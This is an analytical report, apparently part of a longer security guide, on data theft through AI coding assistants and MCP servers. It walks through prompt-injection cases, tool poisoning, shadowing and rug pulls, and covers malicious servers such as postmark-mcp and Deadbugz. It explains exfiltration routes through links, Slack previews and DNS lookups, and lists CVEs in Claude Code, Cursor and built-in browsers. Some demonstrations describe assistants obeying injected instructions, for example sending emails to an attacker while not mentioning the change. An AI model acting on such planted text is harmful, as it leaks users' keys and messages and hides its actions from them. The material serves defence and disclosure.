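On 3 June 2026, the day Tenet contacted Sentry, planted errors appeared unexpectedly at Nutrient (formerly PSPDFKit), which makes document-handling software. Nutrient's *Emerging threats* (2026) describes alerts in the company's live error-monitoring channel that contained a claim that a setting was wrong and instructions to run a diagnostic package. The package's name differed from a genuine Sentry name by one letter. Labels attached to the error seemed to be meant for a machine, with entries specifying which commands it was allowed to run and saying that it did not need to look at the code.

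An engineer searched the web for the error and found nothing, then asked the coding assistant he had been working with to look into the alert. The assistant refused to run the command and warned him to avoid the package, which it called a suspicious imitation. Nutrient's security team then analyzed the package on a disposable virtual machine without running it.

They found a program that would print a reassuring diagnostic report while it sent data to an outside server. The data included all environment variables, the user name, recent commit messages and the addresses of the user's git repositories. It sent the presence and size of well-known credential files, but not their contents. It also checked whether Claude Code, Cursor or another coding assistant was in use.

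This was probably Tenet's own test, although Nutrient treated it as an attack by criminals. The package marked its traffic with a header that named Tenet and called the traffic a responsible-disclosure security scan. Nutrient took the header for a disguise. So does *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, which describes a sister package that reported to the same server with the same header. But according to VPNCentral, Tenet says its campaign used responsible-disclosure headers. The planted text matches too, since Hackread describes a "Resolution" section in Tenet's test that also told the assistant to run a diagnostic. Nutrient had published its account by 5 June, four days before the date on Tenet's post, so an impostor would have had to know about Tenet's campaign before Tenet announced it.

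Neither company has confirmed the link in these accounts, and two details count against it. Tenet says it collected limited metadata and stole no secrets, but Nutrient and OSV both found code that sends every environment variable, including keys. The software vendor Propelex describes the organisations in Tenet's test as "consenting", but Nutrient plainly had not consented. Either the package was Tenet's and both descriptions are wrong, or somebody else was copying Tenet's method and label within days of the first tests.

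Under either explanation, the case shows that a stranger could place a convincing instruction in a real company's monitoring system, where an engineer came across it during ordinary work. It does not show a theft, because nobody at Nutrient ran the package. It also does not show an attack through MCP, because Nutrient never mentions MCP and the engineer may have pasted the alert into his terminal.

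The assistant's refusal is encouraging, but we can't infer much from it about Tenet's 85% figure, because the engineer was already suspicious and pointed the assistant at the command itself. In Tenet's test, the developer asked the assistant to fix a list of errors, and the assistant came across the command as part of that task.

### Ways out

After injecting an instruction, an attacker still has to get the data to a place where they can collect it. They can do this in several ways, most of which use everyday features.

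The simplest way to send data out is in the argument of a tool call, such as the location field of the weather server. An attacker can collect the data if they run the service that receives the argument or can see its records. GitHub's scanner checks these arguments for credentials.

An attacker doesn't need to run a service, because the assistant can publish the data somewhere the attacker can read it, as in the pull request on the Pacman game. Commits, comments and forum posts work equally well, and the place need not be public. General Analysis, an AI-security company, demonstrated this in 2025 with Supabase, which hosts databases for other companies' applications. The attacker sent an application's customer support a message containing instructions for an AI. A developer later asked Cursor, connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server, to show the latest support tickets. The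 assistant read a table of secret tokens and copied them into the attacker's own ticket, where they appeared as a reply. The support staff's accounts could not open that table, but the developer's connection could, because it used a key that overrides the database's rules about who may see which rows.

Links and images can carry data out without anybody publishing or clicking anything. To show an image from the web, an application has to request it from its address, which can have extra text on the end. If the model writes an image link to the attacker's website with a password in the address, the application sends the password as soon as it tries to display the image, even if the image doesn't exist. The attacker then finds the password in the website's log.

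Link previews have the same weakness. When somebody posts a link in Slack, the workplace chat service, Slack's computers visit the page to fetch a title and a picture for the preview. Anthropic once published an MCP server for Slack as an example for developers, and it left this feature on for messages that an assistant posted. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes as Embrace The Red, issued an advisory about the server in 2025. His conference slides from that December, Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), list data exfiltration and automatic tool invocation among the threats that come with prompt injection.

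Suppose a developer lets the assistant post only in a private Slack channel with two trusted colleagues. The assistant reads a web page or file that contains an injection. Following the injected instructions, it takes a key from a settings file and posts a link to the attacker's website with the key in the address. Only the colleagues can read the message, but Slack visits the link within moments, and the attacker's website records the whole address, including the key. This works without the attacker joining the channel or the colleagues clicking anything.

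Restricting who could read the message therefore did not stop the data from reaching others. The fix was small, because a program that posts to Slack can ask Slack not to preview links, but Anthropic had already retired the server and did not patch it. Users who kept the old version remained vulnerable. Rehberger's advisory describes a demonstrated weakness, not a known theft. It also shows that the approval prompt might help little here, because the user would see a request to post a message with a link in the right channel and would have to inspect the end of a long address to find anything wrong.

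An assistant that can run commands can also leak data less visibly, through the lookups a computer makes to find a website's numerical address before connecting. The computer sends the site's name to a chain of name servers, the last of which belongs to the domain's owner. An attacker can have the assistant look up a name that begins with a piece of the stolen data and ends with the attacker's domain, and the attacker's name server records the full name. Even a command that tests whether a website is reachable triggers the lookup. Firewalls that block connections to unknown websites often let these lookups through, because most software that uses the internet depends on them.

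A stricter firewall permits only a short list of addresses the developer needs, such as GitHub, npm and the model provider. This blocks the attacker's own website, but the listed services accept uploads from anyone with an account. The injected text can include a key to the attacker's account on one of these services, and the assistant then uploads the user's files there. The firewall allows the connection, which is usually encrypted, because the address is on its list. It cannot detect that the account belongs to someone else.

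## How do malicious MCP servers steal data?

An attacker who writes an MCP server can steal data through its code or its tool descriptions, without planting text in anyone's bug tracker or error log. Once a user connects the server, its code can steal files or copy any data that passes through the server, without involving the model. The tool descriptions can contain instructions that lead the model to steal data using the assistant's access, which may cover the user's files, the conversation so far and every other connected server.

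An attacker can use a tool's description to get the assistant to read files that the server can't reach. A remote server can't access the user's disk, and neither can a local one in a well-made sandbox, but the assistant often can. A local server outside a sandbox could open the files itself, but using a description may still help the attacker, because a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss a server whose only hostile part is English text.

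### Instructions in a tool description

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which demonstrated the attack on Cursor. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected Cursor to a server with one tool, which added two numbers. The tool also accepted a third argument, a free-text note unnecessary for addition. Its description contained instructions for the model to read Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's private SSH key before using the tool, to put the contents of both in the note, and to cover this up by explaining how addition works.

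The assistant complied, and the server received both files. Cursor asked for approval before the tool call, but its prompt showed only a short summary. Even the expanded view left out the SSH key, so a user who read all the details could still have approved the theft. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs, but in April 2025 Cursor's prompt did not show them in full.

Invariant Labs writes that the weakness also affects Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier, but both experiments in its post use Cursor. The post doesn't name the model or report how many attempts failed. It shows that the attack can work, but only controlled tests can show how often it succeeds against current models.

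A hostile tool description can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes one that instructs the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". People tend to thank an assistant at the end of a task, when the conversation contains the most information. An attacker could instead choose as the trigger any text that looks like an API key or the name of an internal project, to collect fewer but more valuable conversations. A user who tries the tool for a minute without typing the trigger would notice nothing unusual.

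### How one server can misuse another

Because all connected servers' descriptions share one context, a description from one server can contain instructions about another server's tools, which researchers call shadowing.

In its second Cursor experiment, Invariant Labs connected a trusted server that sent emails and a hostile one that offered to add numbers. The hostile server's tool description included a claim that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a certain address, which belonged to the attacker. Cursor's assistant then sent the user's emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The assistant didn't mention the change in its replies, so it was visible only in the arguments of the tool call.

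A week later the same researchers tried this on private messages. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user has connected a trusted server that reads and sends WhatsApp messages, along with an attacker's server whose only tool returns a fact of the day. The attack went as follows:

1. When the user installed the attacker's server, its description was harmless, and the user approved it.
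2. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description. This one contained instructions for using the WhatsApp server: send every message to the attacker's number, and attach the list of recent chats.
3. The user asked the assistant to send somebody a message. The assistant sent it to the attacker with the chats attached.

The assistant never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so the user never saw an approval prompt for it. The prompt for the WhatsApp message showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi". A long stretch of blank space pushed the stolen chats out of view to the right, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. A user could have caught the attack by checking the number, but many people know their contacts only by name.

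WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the theft, because the message was sent from the user's own account to the attacker. Sandboxing the hostile server would not have prevented it either, since the server only supplied text. Invariant Labs writes that the attack can take the user's "entire" chat history, but adds "when in context". The instructions told the assistant to send the result of an earlier request to list the chats, so the attacker received what the assistant had already loaded, which may be much less than the full history on the phone.

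In a rug pull, an attacker replaces a tool description after the user has approved it. Some applications showed users the description when they added a server but did not tell them when the description changed. An attacker could also have the server supply the hostile text for only one afternoon, or only to users at one company, and anyone who examined the server later would find the harmless version.

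Two days after publishing, the researchers added an experiment without a malicious server. They put the instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message to the user, and the assistant leaked the user's contacts when it listed the chats. This was harder because the text from the tool description did not work unchanged, and they had to make the message imitate the format of the WhatsApp server's results. They suggest that training leads models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, and that descriptions are more prominent in the context. One setup is not enough to confirm this explanation, but if it is right, an attack through an installed malicious server is more likely to work than one through text planted in a bug report.

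Willison, who does not sell a scanner, considers shadowing a serious problem. He argues that language models will "trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens" (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads). On this view, a server's author can influence everything the assistant can do, even if the server itself does very little.

### Deadbugz: a description that changes after three calls

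In August 2026, a server that worked much like the WhatsApp demonstration appeared in public. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a post for the security company Pillar Security, describes the server, which was called "productivity-suite" and had two working tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, changed the descriptions and prompts it supplied. The new text contained instructions to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, the history of typed commands and the settings for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers. It also contained an instruction to hide the search from the user.

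MCP lets a server notify the application that its tools have changed, so that the application fetches the list again. This has legitimate uses, such as adding tools after a user logs in. Deadbugz used it to insert new text into the context of an assistant that was already connected. Waiting before making the change also helped the server avoid detection, since a reviewer or an automated scanner may well stop after one or two calls.

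To spread the server, somebody using a single GitHub account proposed changes to 23 public projects, most of them concerned with AI or developer tools. All 23 pull requests came within 74 minutes on the evening of 10 August. They fell into these groups:

| Pull requests | What they would have added |
|---|---|
| 17 | The remote server, in the project's MCP configuration |
| 4 | A hidden Python file in the user's home folder, to run as a local server |
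| 2 | A listing in a directory of servers |

If a maintainer had accepted one of the 17 proposed changes, people who later opened the project in an assistant could have found the server already in its settings. The four that pointed to a hidden file in the user's home folder would have needed another step to work, because changing a project doesn't by itself put a file there.

None of the projects had merged the change when Fogel checked. Maintainers had closed 19 of the pull requests, and four were still open. That is good evidence that spreading the server through pull requests failed. Fogel names no victims, but the unmerged pull requests don't quite rule them out, since anyone could have connected to the server directly.

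Fogel tested the server by sending it harmless text. After three calls, it returned the hostile instructions, which matched the source code that the same account had published. The post does not report whether any assistant obeyed them. The purpose is also less clear than the word "campaign" suggests. The account's owner had published the hostile code under the same name as the pull requests and linked the account to a profile on X, which a careful thief would have avoided. The owner may have been a clumsy criminal or someone showing off, but either way, a user who connected the server would have been exposed.

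### postmark-mcp: a hidden copy of each email

The postmark-mcp server stole data through its code. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other companies' applications, had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. Somebody else took the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name.

In version 1.0.16, the uploader added one line to the tool that sends emails. The line blind-copied each message to an outside address, which the other recipients couldn't see. Koi Security, which sells software for vetting packages, discovered the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

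An approval prompt could accurately show the user the recipient, subject and text that the model had filled in, but not the extra address, which the server added after the user had agreed. The server then correctly reported that it had sent the email.

The data at risk was whatever people sent through the tool, including password resets, invoices and internal memos. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, in which a separate tool for sending emails from a template did not add the blind copy. Koi Security's phrase "every email" is therefore slightly too broad.

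Koi Security also estimated how many emails the attacker received, in what it called a "guestimate":

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads per week | 1,500 | Download count |
| Share in active use | 20% | Assumption |
| Organisations using it | 300 | 1,500 × 20% |
| Emails per organisation per day | 10 to 50 | Assumption |
| Emails copied per day | 3,000 to 15,000 | 300 × 10 to 50 |

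The download count is the only measured number in this calculation, and it doesn't support the estimate's assumption of a steady 1,500 downloads a week. According to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025), the package had 1,643 downloads in total. It had existed for about ten days.

Many of the downloads were probably not by people. Whenever somebody publishes a new version of an npm package, mirror sites and security scanners download it automatically. *Download pumping*, by the security vendor Tenable, measured this in 2026 by publishing test packages that nobody had any reason to install. Each new version got between 100 and 150 downloads. Postmark-mcp had at least 17 versions, counting the 15 that Koi Security found harmless and the hostile 1.0.16 and 1.0.18. At Tenable's rate, automated systems would have downloaded them at least 1,700 times, which is more than the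 package's total. Automated traffic may have been lighter in 2025, so some people may well have installed the package, but we can't tell from the download count whether 300 people did or three.

The dates also limit estimates of the damage. According to Snyk's timeline, the first version appeared on 15 September 2025, the latest malicious version appeared on 17 September, and the package was gone from npm by 25 September. Even on Koi Security's assumptions, eight days would give between 24,000 and 120,000 stolen emails. Installed copies kept working after that, so the theft could continue wherever nobody had removed the server.

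The package was two days old when the hostile version appeared. This also undermines part of Koi Security's account, which describes a respected developer who betrayed users after his tool had become part of their daily work. A plan to steal from the start fits the dates better.

Postmark says that it had nothing to do with the package, that its service remained secure, and that the package was "stealing user emails". It doesn't say how many emails or customers were affected, and the number of victims is still unknown. Postmark may be able to count the stolen emails from its records, because the server sent the hidden copies to the attacker's address through Postmark's service. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which credits a Google security team, separately confirms that version 1.0.16 introduced the theft.

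When Koi Security contacted the developer, he deleted the package without replying. The three companies advised users to remove the server, replace any credentials they had sent by email, and search their email logs. The logs were useful because the stolen copies had passed through the victims' own Postmark accounts.

### Servers that steal at installation

A malicious package can also steal data during installation, before any application has started the server, because npm lets packages run scripts at that stage. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) records a package called "mcp-server-github". The real GitHub server had a similar name that began with the Model Context Protocol project's prefix, so a user who left out the prefix got the impostor. The impostor's installation script sent out the computer's name and the folder the user was working in.

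OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) describes a package called "mcp-server-pg" whose script collected the user name, git settings, project contributors' email addresses, and comments from the user's public SSH keys. Together, these details identify the person and their employer, and an attacker could use them to pick targets for a second attack. They would not give access to an account, as public keys are meant to be shared.

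Other attackers wanted full control of the machine. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025), a report for the software company JFrog, describes three servers in the public library of Python packages. All three contained the same code, which opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the user's computer. The attacker disclosed in the Chinese-language documentation that the servers ran system commands and connected to an outside address at startup. Korolevski suspects this was meant to make the behavior look innocent. The three servers had 1,600 downloads between them, a count as doubtful as postmark-mcp's.

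### The cloned Oura server

Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote an MCP server that lets an assistant read data from the Oura ring, which tracks its wearer's sleep. *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by Straiker, a company that sells protection for AI agents, reports that attackers copied Korbak's project and added malware.

The attackers published their version on GitHub and got it listed on MCP Market, a public directory of servers. Straiker says they first spent months building a network of at least five fake accounts, which copied the project and appeared as its contributors. The evidence that these accounts were fake is circumstantial. Straiker cites their recent creation dates and similar activity, as well as Korbak's absence from the list of contributors, which it calls "the smoking gun". His absence is much weaker evidence than the malware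 itself, because it shows only that someone had separated the copy from its original author, which people also do for other reasons.

The displayed source code matched the original, but the download contained one extra file, a heavily disguised script that installed SmartLoader, a program criminals have used since 2024 to deliver other malware. SmartLoader set itself to restart automatically under a name resembling an audio driver. It then downloaded StealC, which searched for saved browser passwords, login sessions, Discord tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys and API credentials. Straiker says the ring's health data was also a target, though its technical analysis of StealC lists only credentials and wallets.

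Straiker writes that the attack exposed "thousands of developers", but it gives no count of downloads, infections or stolen accounts. The directory may have had thousands of visitors who never looked at this server. Straiker also mentions possible links to China, but it bases this on one account, which isn't enough to show who was responsible. It advised companies to list the MCP servers their staff had installed and check who had really written each one. Straiker doesn't say whether MCP Market removed the listing.

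The campaign seems to have grown. *Agentbaiting*, by the software company Island, later confirmed roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories connected with SmartLoader. Some posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an assistant a task. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up malicious repositories without being given a link. A developer who asks an assistant to find a server can't assume that the assistant has checked it.

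### MIOU: theft before the first tool call

On 26 November 2026 Apiiro published a report on an operation it calls MIOU. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers that supposedly worked with Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges. Traders on these exchanges collect points that may entitle them to free tokens, and the servers were presented as a way to check a wallet's points. To install one, a user had to copy the project from GitHub and add it to the settings of Claude, Cursor or another assistant.

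A short addition to the server's main function launched a second task in the background as soon as the assistant started the server, which applications normally do to list its tools. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server began downloading an encrypted program about 18 seconds after the first start and about seven seconds after a later one. The assistant had not yet called a tool, so nothing had triggered an approval prompt.

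The download contained two pieces of malware. One was Beretta, a stealer that Apiiro had not found in any earlier report. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), Beretta targets about 200 browsers, wallets and other applications, including the password manager KeePass and the chat services Telegram and Discord. It runs in memory, which makes it harder for antivirus software to detect. Security feeds had labelled it StealC, the program in the Oura case, but Apiiro found that its encryption and configuration format were different.

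The other piece of malware monitored the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text. Cryptocurrency addresses are long, so people copy them instead of typing them. When a user copied one, the malware replaced it with one of 23 addresses written into its code, and a user who didn't notice the change sent the money to the attackers.

Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices, with the first payments arriving in February. Apiiro left transfers between the attackers' own wallets out of this total. The Hacker News points out that the amount received is different from what victims lost.

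The losses could be larger, because the figure leaves out anything the attackers took with stolen passwords and wallet keys. Three other wallets were empty within three minutes of receiving just enough money to pay transaction fees, which Apiiro takes as a sign that the attackers held the keys. But the figure may also include payments unrelated to MCP. Only two of the 36 repositories active at the time of the report were MCP servers, and the others included trading bots and wallet tools. We can't say how much of the money, if any, came from people who installed one of the two servers, and Apiiro didn't publish the number of victims.

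The operators made their projects easy to find. Apiiro ran 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. It also examined 1,319 accounts that had starred (GitHub's version of a "like"), copied or commented on the projects, and 1,222 of them (93%) looked as if they had been created in batches. An automated program had written 26,407 of the 26,511 commits, which made the projects look active.

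The result for the 18 searches is worrying because it shows that a developer looking for this kind of software could follow the usual practice of picking the first result with plenty of stars and recent activity, and end up with a stealer. But the result depends on the searches Apiiro chose, so it doesn't mean that a third of all GitHub searches lead to malware. It also doesn't mean that one of the two MCP servers came first each time.

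GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by the day Apiiro's report appeared, but the operators were still adding new ones two days later, according to ThreatRoundup. The operators published nothing on npm or PyPI, so scanners that watch those registries could not have caught the servers. Apiiro released detection rules that companies can use to look for infected machines.

### How many servers are malicious?

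There is no good estimate of how many MCP servers steal data. In *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google, used an AI model to read the code of servers on GitHub and flagged nearly 8% as possibly malicious. That would be about 1,400 servers if the rate applies to all 17,845 repositories. VirusTotal called the audit preliminary and warned that code can contain serious flaws without any bad intent. For example, a server that runs whatever command it receives may be malicious or just carelessly written. The share of servers that actually steal data is therefore probably much smaller than 8%.

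Public directories do little to separate malicious servers from safe ones. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 listed servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some listings pointed to expired domains. Anyone can buy an expired domain and answer the requests meant for the old server. The buyer could then carry out a rug pull, replacing a server that users had already approved with a malicious one.

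### What prompts and reviews would have caught

Users have two obvious chances to stop a malicious server, first when they decide whether to install it and again when the assistant asks to use a tool. The table shows how much each would have helped.

| Case | Approval prompt | Review before installation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition tool (demonstration) | Appeared, but Cursor left out the stolen key | The full description gave the attack away |
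| WhatsApp (demonstration) | Appeared, with the stolen chats out of view | The first description was harmless |
| Deadbugz | Could have stopped the assistant reading a key | A short test looked harmless, but the published code contained the trigger |
| postmark-mcp | Showed a normal email, without the hidden copy | Versions before 1.0.16 were clean |
| Oura clone | The malware ran as a separate program | The source code looked right, but the download had an extra file |
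| MIOU | The malware ran before any tool call | The startup code gave it away, but the stars and activity were reassuring |

Approval prompts help most against Deadbugz, where the model has to request each file. A user who asked for a paragraph to be formatted should be suspicious of a request to open an SSH key. But the prompts help only if the assistant asks before reading files and the user hasn't already chosen to always allow it. When the server's own code steals the data, better prompts for tool calls would make no difference, and the user's last real decision is whether to start the program.

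A careful review of the code would have exposed MIOU. ThreatRoundup advises users to read the part of a server that runs at startup, and to distrust a Python project that contains large files of unreadable data. Few people who want to check their trading points will do this, and some could not. Even someone who read the Oura clone's source code would have missed the malware if they then installed the ready-made download without comparing the two. Malware already on the machine can also add a server to the assistant's settings without anyone reviewing it.

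Reviewing a server once doesn't show whether its next version is safe. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the user fixes the exact version and the application refuses any other. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept their emails private. Pinning can't protect users of a remote server, because its operator can change the program at any time without the user downloading anything. For remote servers, Fogel wants applications to compare each tool's description with the one the user approved, and to ask for approval again if it has changed.

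Users can also wait before installing anything new. Tenable recommends waiting three or four days because, it says, security companies usually find malicious packages within a couple of days. That wait would have been too short for postmark-mcp, whose malicious version came out on 17 September, eight days before Snyk's warning.

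## Which software flaws have exposed users' data?

In some cases, a mistake in the assistant, the server or the software connecting them has let an outsider get past a check meant to protect the user. A malicious server can steal data without such a flaw, because the user has agreed to run it.

Researchers and vendors record many of these flaws in a public catalogue, which gives each one a CVE number. Many also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. A high score doesn't mean anyone has exploited the flaw. The table lists the versions affected by the main flaws that have CVE numbers.

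| Flaw | Affected versions | What an attacker could do | Who fixed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code before 1.0.111 | Run commands when the user opened a project | Anthropic, September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code before 2.0.65 | Receive the user's Anthropic API key | Anthropic, December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor before 1.3.9 | Use injected text to add and start a server | Cursor, 2025 |
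| CVE-2025-6514 | mcp-remote 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | Run commands from a remote server | The program's maintainer, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-68143, 68144 and 68145 | Anthropic's Git server before 2025.12.18 | Get the assistant to reach files outside the permitted project | Anthropic, by December 2025 |

### Projects that act before the user trusts them

Developers often download a stranger's project to try it out or fix a bug. When they open it, a coding assistant typically asks whether they trust the folder. A project can include its own settings for the assistant, such as which MCP servers to start, so the assistant should ignore those settings until the developer has answered.

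*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in Claude Code. The first involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. The trust dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", so the researchers expected Claude Code to ask again before running a hook. But the project's hook ran immediately once they accepted the dialog. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

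The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, took effect before the user had accepted anything. A project lists its MCP servers in one file, and a separate settings file could approve them in advance so that teammates did not have to approve each one by hand. An attacker who could change the project could edit both files, adding a server and approving it. The researchers tested this with a harmless command that opened the Calculator while the trust dialog was still waiting for an answer. They then used a command that gave them control of the machine.

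CVE-2026-21852 could expose a user's API key without starting an MCP server. Claude Code normally sends its model requests to Anthropic, but a project could change the address setting to send them to an attacker. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the full API key, before the user had answered whether they trusted the project. HackerNoon (2026) lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected.

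A thief could use the key to run up charges and possibly to read a team's files. Anthropic lets customers group keys into workspaces, and every key in a workspace can use any file uploaded there. In their own test workspace, the researchers could not download an uploaded file directly, but they could have Claude copy it and then download the copy, which Anthropic's system allowed because Claude had created it. A stolen key therefore exposes the files uploaded to its workspace, but not the code on colleagues' laptops.

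Claude Code now waits for the user to accept the trust dialog before starting a project's server or contacting a model. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the fixes, Anthropic only delayed these dangerous steps, so a user who accepts a malicious project could presumably still start its server or send it a key.

The dialog also offers little protection if the attacker adds the settings to a project the developer already trusts. Donenfeld and Vanunu warn that a pull request could include these settings alongside useful code, since reviewers tend to treat configuration files as harmless. Whoever sent the Deadbugz pull requests tried something similar. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic Patched Remote Code Execution and API Theft Flaws in Claude Code* advises developers to be as suspicious of these files as of programs.

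There is no public evidence that criminals used CVE-2025-59536. OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook*, an entry in a vulnerability-tracking service, gives it a CVSS score of 8.7 but lists no known exploitation as of 5 November 2026. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because a victim would only have seen Claude Code start up as usual.

Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, had the same kind of flaw as Anthropic's software. The flaw, CVE-2026-12957, let a project's settings take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project.

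### Assistants that can edit their own settings

In 2025, Cursor's assistant could write files, and Cursor started any server newly listed in its configuration file without asking the user. Aim Labs, a security company's research team, showed that an attacker could combine these two features. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-54135.

In the demonstration, the attacker posted a prompt injection in a public Slack channel. The user had connected Cursor to Slack and asked for a summary of recent messages. The assistant read the injected instructions and added a new server to the list, and Cursor ran the attacker's command to start it.

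Cursor asked for approval before the assistant changed an existing settings file of this kind, but not before it created a new one. Projects that had no server list yet were therefore more exposed.

With this flaw, the model only had to write one file. The attacker's own program could then steal data without further action by the model, as in the Sentry attack.

An assistant may also leak data by writing a file that the code editor acts on. The Hacker News (2025) describes this among more than 30 flaws that researchers found in AI coding tools. Injected instructions lead the assistant to read a sensitive file and then write a new file that refers to a schema on the attacker's website. Editors fetch such schemas automatically to check a file's format. If the assistant puts the stolen data in the schema's address, the editor sends it to the attacker. Slack's link previews can leak data in a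 similar way.

The article lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot and several other products as affected. Three of them received CVE numbers for the flaw: Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097) and JetBrains Junie (CVE-2025-58335). Anthropic dealt with the problem in Claude Code through a security warning, which leaves the user to judge when reading and writing files could be dangerous.

### Flaws in servers and connecting software

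CVE-2025-6514 let a remote server run commands on the user's machine through mcp-remote, a local program that connects applications built for local servers to remote ones.

When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. mcp-remote did not check this address properly. JFrog, which found the flaw, showed that a malicious server could send an address that made the user's computer run a command. On Windows the attacker could choose the whole command, while on macOS and Linux JFrog demonstrated more limited control.

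The user only had to connect to a malicious server for the attack to work. It didn't require a tool call, so the approval prompt could not stop it. A server the user had good reason to trust could also be dangerous if an attacker took it over or intercepted an unencrypted connection to it.

In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in the Git server that Anthropic publishes as an example for developers. The server lets an assistant read a project's change history and add to it. A user could restrict the server to one project, but the server did not check that later tool calls stayed within that project (CVE-2025-68145). One tool could turn any folder on the machine into a Git project (CVE-2025-68143), and others passed the model's arguments to Git without filtering out dangerous options (CVE-2025-68144).

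An attacker without access to the machine could exploit these flaws through text the assistant read, such as a project's documentation. Cyata also showed that the flaws, combined with the filesystem server, could let the attacker run code. A user who checks servers one at a time could miss this risk because each might look acceptable.

Only the server's own code enforced the limit to one project, as with the filesystem server's list of folders. The developer had to add a check to every tool, and even the company that created MCP had missed some.

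### Browsers built into assistants

Many coding assistants now include a browser so that the user and the model can look at a website they are building. An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. It prevents pages from running commands on the computer and local files from reading other files, and only the browser controls what appears in the address bar.

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, published flaws in five of these built-in browsers under the name EMBRACE. The firm had recently reported an attack through a planted instruction file called AGENTS.md. In *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Zorz (2026) writes that all five vendors had loosened the usual rules so that the assistant could preview local projects or read open pages. None of the EMBRACE attacks needed an MCP server.

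| Product | What the researchers could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read files across the disk from one local page | No fix announced by 30 October; OpenAI said it was working on one |
| VS Code | Same | Microsoft declined the report; no fix in the highlights of the 2 December release |
| Claude Desktop | Same | Anthropic declined the report but accepted a matching one; no confirmed fix |
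| Cursor | Run a program after a page visit and one key press | Cursor fixed it on 1 October, without naming a version |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | GitHub fixed it in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |

The file-reading attack began with a project that looked like an ordinary financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up, and the assistant offered a link to a page in the project. When the developer clicked the link, the page invisibly began collecting files from the rest of the disk. On the researchers' machine, it found and sent out SSH keys, npm tokens and the settings files where developers often keep passwords.

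Codex did not limit which files a local page could read. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a page to its project folder but applied the restriction only to the page itself. Web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start, could still read any file the user could.

Microsoft declined the vulnerability report because VS Code already asks users whether they trust a project. This reasoning has some merit, since a trusted project can run code in other ways, and that code can read the same files. But Microsoft had also chosen to confine local pages to their folder, and that restriction didn't work. Someone opening a document to read it would not expect it to behave like a program, even in a trusted project.

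Forever Security's Gal Weizman argues that the trust prompt gives no protection, because assistants are unusable unless users accept it and "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He gives no figures. Most users plausibly accept, but some refuse, and the prompt may still prevent an attack on them.

Anthropic also cited the trust prompt when it declined the report that Forever Security filed on 23 July, but it accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, describes the two reports as equivalent and writes that neither Anthropic nor the researchers say whether a fix exists.

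Noma's research team also found a similar flaw, SneakPeek, in Claude Code's desktop application. In *SneakPeek*, Blanco (2026) explains that the application automatically displayed web pages that the assistant read or edited. If a user asked Claude to review a malicious page larger than 256 kilobytes, the page could steal SSH keys and Amazon credentials without the user clicking anything. According to 三村 (2026), in *Claude Code DesktopのHTMLプレビューに脆弱性「SneakPeek」*, Anthropic scored the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and fixed it on 17 August in Claude Desktop 1.30096.1. In *Claude Code Desktop Flaw Let Malicious HTML Steal Developer Credentials*, Ahmed (2026) also places the flaw in the preview pane.

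SneakPeek and the EMBRACE flaw may overlap, but the report dates don't match. Noma reported SneakPeek on 4 July, while the report that resembled Forever Security's came on 24 July. Versions 1.30096.1 and later include a fix for SneakPeek, but users can't assume that it also covers EMBRACE.

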